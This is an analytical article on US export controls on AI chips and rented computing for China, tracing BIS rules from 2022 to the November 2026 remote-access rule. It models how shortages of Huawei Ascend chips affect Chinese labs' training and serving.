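On December 2, 2026, Reuters reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, The Straits Times). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget. It would move most of the rest if it lost access to Nvidia altogether.

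The money would go to several chipmakers. Huawei would remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier, and Tencent might spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba would buy more from T-Head, and ByteDance would spend more on chips it designs itself while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. The three companies had not settled the amounts because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the November rule.

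Smaller buyers had been moving the same way since the summer. In a Bloomberg survey, executives expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic chips over the following 12 months, up from 30%, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. Fortune (2026) notes that the survey covered only 60 executives, in software, finance, manufacturing and retail.

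Chinese factories may not be able to fill the new orders. Fifteen billion yuan, half of Tencent's planned minimum, would buy about 135,000 Atlas 350 cards, or about six weeks of Huawei's total Ascend output at its early-2026 pace. Alibaba plans to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips overseas. Companies that design chips but used to have them made abroad may have to compete with Huawei for space at SMIC, because TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and steered them towards much older processes.

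Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. If Chinese chips were a ready substitute, the companies could move the money to them without cutting the total. In the short run, the extra orders will probably raise Huawei's prices more than its output. Higher prices still help Huang's case over a longer period, since the profits can pay for new factories.

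Forecasts of the Chinese share are also easy to misread, because the share can rise without Chinese companies supplying more chips. If Nvidia had shipped nothing in the first half of 2026 and everyone else had shipped the same number of chips, the five Chinese companies in IDC's count would have had 71% of the market instead of 47%. JPMorgan expects locally made chips to meet about 80% of China's demand for AI infrastructure by 2028, up from about 40% in 2025, according to Freedom Bunker. The forecast is plausible, but the bank earns money when clients trade shares in the companies it writes about, and it was telling them at the time that China's "AI trade is not over".

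New factories also depend on foreign machines. Goldman expects Chinese suppliers to provide 38% of the country's chipmaking equipment by 2028, up from 26% in 2025, which would leave most of the market to foreign companies.

### If serving takes every Ascend

The lab with 4,000 Blackwells shows how a shortage of Ascends affects training. Serving its users would take 4,000 Blackwells, or 12,800 Ascends at 3.2 Ascends per Blackwell. The table gives the lab's capacity for development work, half of which is inference, such as writing answers for reinforcement learning.

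| Ascends the lab can buy | Blackwells needed for serving | Development capacity, in Blackwells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 6,400 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 12,800 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 25,600 | 0 | 8,000 |

In the third row, serving uses all the lab's Ascends. The lab can still train on all its Blackwells, but those chips must also generate the answers for reinforcement learning, so the lab does half as much development as it would with 25,600 Ascends. With fewer than 12,800 Ascends, it has to move some Blackwells from training to serving or turn users away.

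If Chinese labs in general are in this position, their largest training runs still depend on Nvidia chips, and the supply of Ascends determines how many Nvidia chips they can spare for training. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory would then slow training even though no lab was training on Ascends.

Pre-training on Ascends would also become expensive. Nine Ascends do the work of one Blackwell in training but almost three in serving. Cunningham estimates that a final run of Kimi K3's size would occupy 50,000 Ascends for 49 days. At DeepSeek's off-peak figure of 118 yuan per chip per hour, those chips could earn about 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) from customers in that time. A lab would have good reason to give up that revenue only if it couldn't get enough Nvidia chips or valued independence from them very highly.

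Huawei's Xu told reporters that he thought a good number of Chinese developers would begin training on 950DT systems in 2027. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, expects six or seven Chinese labs to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, and says this requires clusters about the size of the 256,000-chip system that Huawei is testing. Building one for each lab would take all of Huawei's Ascend output for 16 to 19 months at its early-2026 pace, leaving none for running models.

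## What US export rules restrict, and how they treat rented computing and inference

Because Ascends are so scarce, Chinese labs still depend on Nvidia chips for most of their largest training runs, and US export rules determine how many they can legally buy or rent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It keeps a list of controlled items, and companies must apply for a licence to ship them to China, which BIS can refuse.

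Whether a chip is on the list depends mainly on its arithmetic speed and, in the first version of the rules, on its links to other chips. The buyer's plans to train or serve models don't matter. But a limit on arithmetic speed affects the two very differently, because training needs more arithmetic and decode needs more memory bandwidth.

### Arithmetic speed and links

Under BIS's first controls on AI chips, from October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits. One was 600 GB a second for its links to other chips. The other was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, in the measure BIS now uses. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

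Nvidia's H800 matched the H100 in arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but its links ran at 400 GB a second instead of 900, so it didn't need a licence. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for relying too much on link speed and underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which supports both points.

In October 2023, BIS replaced its limit on links with one on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres. BIS wanted to stop companies from buying many small chips that together matched a restricted one. A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600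 and its density at least 5.92. A second tier, with somewhat lighter rules, begins at a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 limits | Licence under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
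| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | Not yet on sale | No |

### The H20 as a serving chip

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 change. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, which the limits didn't cover. According to Yan and colleagues' figures, it generates text almost as fast as an H800 but is a poor chip for training. The 2023 limits therefore stopped Nvidia from selling the H800, a good training chip, in China but still let it sell a chip that runs trained models well.

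In *Ban the H20* (March 2025), Somala objected that the rules focused on training hardware just as inference was becoming a source of progress in its own right, because reasoning models and agents do so much inference and also produce data for further training. Reinforcement learning has since strengthened this argument.

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese AI companies that summer, and argues that chip restrictions hurt these companies most when they run models for users. Moonshot publicly admitted that its new Kimi K2 model was very slow. The H20 restriction probably contributed, but K2 was also new and popular, and high demand can overload a service even without export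 controls.

The White House reversed the decision in July 2025. In August, President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, but that same month Chinese regulators told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips.

### Selling the H200

Trump went further in December 2025, saying that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. Under a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The government collects its share as a 25% tariff, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), an article by the data-centre services company Introl.

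The case-by-case review policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, according to Compute Law Blog (2026). The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 GB a second. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both, at 36,000 and 8,000. BIS rarely uses memory bandwidth to sort AI chips, and here it only determines which applications get this review.

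Sellers also have to meet several conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the total TPP a seller exports can't exceed 50% of the total it ships to US customers. BIS also requires an independent lab to test every shipment and buyers to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

By its specifications, an H200 has 44% of a Blackwell B200's arithmetic speed and 60% of its memory bandwidth. The lab with 16,000 Ascends needs 3.2 of them to match a Blackwell at serving and nine at training, so an H200 would do the work of about two Ascends in serving and four in training. A lab with too few Ascends to serve its users would probably use its H200s for serving, but one whose Ascends already handled its users would do better to train on the H200s. This supports the view in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing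 Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales would help China develop better frontier models.

So far the policy has had little effect, mostly because China has kept the chips out. The US has also been less permissive than the policy change suggests. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without a decision, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

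### Memory, machines and Ascends

Other rules are meant to limit how many AI chips China can make. The October 2022 controls covered chipmaking machines as well as chips, and BIS has extended them several times. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It restricts memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB a second per square millimetre, which covers essentially all the HBM used in AI chips. BIS had left memory bandwidth out of its limits on finished chips, but this rule restricted the part that provides most of it.

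In January 2025, BIS gave foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, stricter tests for deciding whether a customer's chip is an AI chip that needs a licence (BIS, 2025). The November 2026 rule tightened those tests for Chinese designers. The Financial Times has since reported that TSMC and Samsung were pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to ChinaTalk. ByteDance and Baidu use chips of their own design, so if the pause covers AI chips, it could reduce the number they have for running models.

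BIS also claims some authority over Huawei's Ascend chips. US rules can apply to foreign products made with American technology, and in May 2025 BIS issued guidance that using an Ascend "risks violating" them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS can do little to enforce this inside China, where labs advertise their use of Ascends. The guidance probably matters more to foreign cloud companies that might have served Chinese models on Huawei chips.

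### Renting instead of buying

Until recently, the rules were much clearer about buying chips than about renting time on them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. The October 2023 rule required a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting.

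In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers about cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese customers. It called such training a red flag that the chips might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the chip limits, this warning was specifically about training, but it didn't ban rentals. A year later, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences for chips they buy, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

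Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting computing on a large scale. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. In figures it calls illustrative, ChinaTalk estimates that rented computing made up about a fifth of China's total in November 2026, and a third of the computing China could use to train the most advanced models. It estimates that this third was equivalent to 1.2 million H100s.

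### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, BIS put into force an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". An interim final rule takes effect immediately, but the agency can revise it after public comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers customers from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.

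"Significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) in total, at one data centre or at several that work as one. The National Law Review has calculated how many chips that takes.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 because BIS uses a chip's highest score in any number format. The two chips are equally fast on 8-bit numbers, but the B300 is faster on 4-bit numbers.

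Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about Chinese users. The rule also applies if a data centre begins such a service with chips it already has. Data centres that were already providing such a service have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, and BIS will consider applications case by case. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but excludes companies based in the United States.

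BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 rule. It now says that the phrase "for an entity" always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advised companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report their own violations.

That reading could be challenged, because BIS had earlier advised that computing services fell outside the rules. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law.

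### Training and inference under the new rule

The rule counts the arithmetic that the chips could do, whether the customer uses them for training, inference or anything else. The only exemption based on use is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't extend to systems that include generative models, so a chatbot doesn't qualify. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts computing power that a non-Chinese customer uses to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

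The threshold is low enough to cover a large inference service. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s totaling about 32 million TPP and served its models in early 2025 on H800s totaling about 28 million, so either cluster would be well over the limit.

In practice, the threshold hinders training more than inference. By DePue's estimate of the computing used for Kimi K3, pre-training it on 333 B200s, just under the threshold, would take about a year and a half. At the speeds DeepSeek measured, serving its agent program, Harness, would take roughly 930 B200s if they ran at full speed all day, so 333 could handle about a third of its traffic.

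Chinese companies also have less need to serve their models from abroad, because most of their customers are in China, where Ascend chips can run the models. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the curbs to have a major effect on the large pre-training runs that flagship models need.

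### Early effects

Moonshot seems to be the most exposed. It rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. One source said the company expects the usual six-month gap between its major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then come out around mid-2027, about a year after K3. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

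The source said that computing capacity in China could not make up the difference, and ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing, 1.2 million H100s, suggests why. By TPP, that equals about 530,000 B200s. At nine Ascends for each of these Blackwell chips, replacing them for training would take about 4.8 million Ascends, or more than four years of Huawei's output at its early-2026 pace. Moonshot nevertheless plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, the harder half of the work, so the rule is already pushing at least one lab towards domestic chips.

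Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also late. The Business Times reports that it missed its planned November release partly because American labs had become better at stopping other companies from training on their models' answers. The delay so far is therefore poor evidence of the new rule's effects, though one source said the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. The Moonshot figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened.

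The effects on suppliers are easier to see. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Bloomberg found that data centres in the region had spare capacity, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware. In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle had cancelled a reported plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

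ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of China's rented computing the rule stops, China's computing power for frontier training will be a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop a little over half of that rented computing to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The delay in models would probably be shorter than the delay in computing power.

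The rule's effect depends largely on enforcement. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule fully and worries that BIS could interpret the exemption for recommender systems too broadly.

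### Three kinds of control

The lab with 4,000 Blackwells and 16,000 Ascends shows how the different controls affect a company that splits its work. Suppose it bought half of its Blackwells and rents the other half abroad. Serving its users takes 4,000 Blackwells or 12,800 Ascends, and it trains on the remaining chips.

| What the lab loses | Blackwells left | Ascends left | Blackwells needed for serving | Training capacity, in Blackwells |
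|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 4,360 |
| Either the bought or the rented Blackwells | 2,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 2,360 |
| Half its Ascends | 4,000 | 8,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Rented Blackwells and half its Ascends | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 |

Losing 8,000 Ascends reduces the lab's training almost as much as losing 2,000 Blackwells. The lab does hardly any training on Ascends, but without those 8,000 it has to move some of its serving to Blackwells. A lab with many more Ascends than it needed for serving would lose much less training.

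Limits on chip sales mainly affect training, because they are based on arithmetic speed, which matters less for serving, and because Chinese chips are better substitutes for Nvidia's in serving. They can also affect serving, as the H20 ban probably did in 2025. The main cost to the United States is Nvidia's lost sales in China, and TSMC and the Korean memory makers that supply Nvidia also lose some business. This cost is small while Nvidia can sell all its chips in other countries, but it would grow if supply caught up with demand. Critics such as Jensen Huang argue that the lost sales go to Huawei and pay for better Ascend chips.

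Limits on rented computing formally cover both training and inference but mostly affect training. Much of the burden falls on other countries, especially Malaysia, whose data centres were built around foreign customers. American suppliers have to investigate their customers' customers, and BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year. *AI Export Controls*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that such laws would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as in rival countries. Another objection is that a company renting an American chip stays dependent on American technology, whereas one that loses access has a reason to train on Ascend chips. Moonshot's approach to Chinese chipmakers gives this objection some support, though the shortage of Ascends will make the change slow.

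Limits on chipmaking machines and memory directly affect serving by restricting the number of Ascends and their memory bandwidth. They also affect training, as the table shows. Supporters of these limits include Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he argues that China's chips should be judged by their quality multiplied by their quantity, and that Huawei's plans up to 2028 show little progress in quality because it is probably stuck with 7-nanometre manufacturing. The later Ascend 950s partly support his argument because they are slower than the 910C at 8-bit arithmetic, but Huawei did improve memory bandwidth, which matters most for serving.

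These controls burden the companies that make the machines and the memory. South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix can't freely sell HBM to Chinese chipmakers, and Introl reports that they now need annual licences to send machines to their own factories in China. A report carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that when the United States restricted machines on its own, toolmakers in other countries won business from Chinese customers. It recommends limiting further controls of this kind and giving allies reasons to join in. Some US senators want allies to adopt matching restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

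Some critics think the production controls have been too weak. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Welch and Schneider (2024) complain that the December 2024 rule made too many concessions to industry and came after Chinese companies had stockpiled equipment. They also think restricting a few items at a time helps China replace them one by one. According to CSIS's history of the controls, SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by 2023, although the 2022 rule aimed to hold it at 14 or 16. These are good reasons to expect leaks and delays, but Huawei's shortage of memory suggests that the controls still limit what it can build.

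Limits on sales and rentals can take effect within months, while limits on production take years to affect the number of chips. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If labs move their pre-training to Ascends, they will depend much less on the chips that Washington can stop them from buying or renting, and the controls on machines and memory will affect their training as well as their serving.
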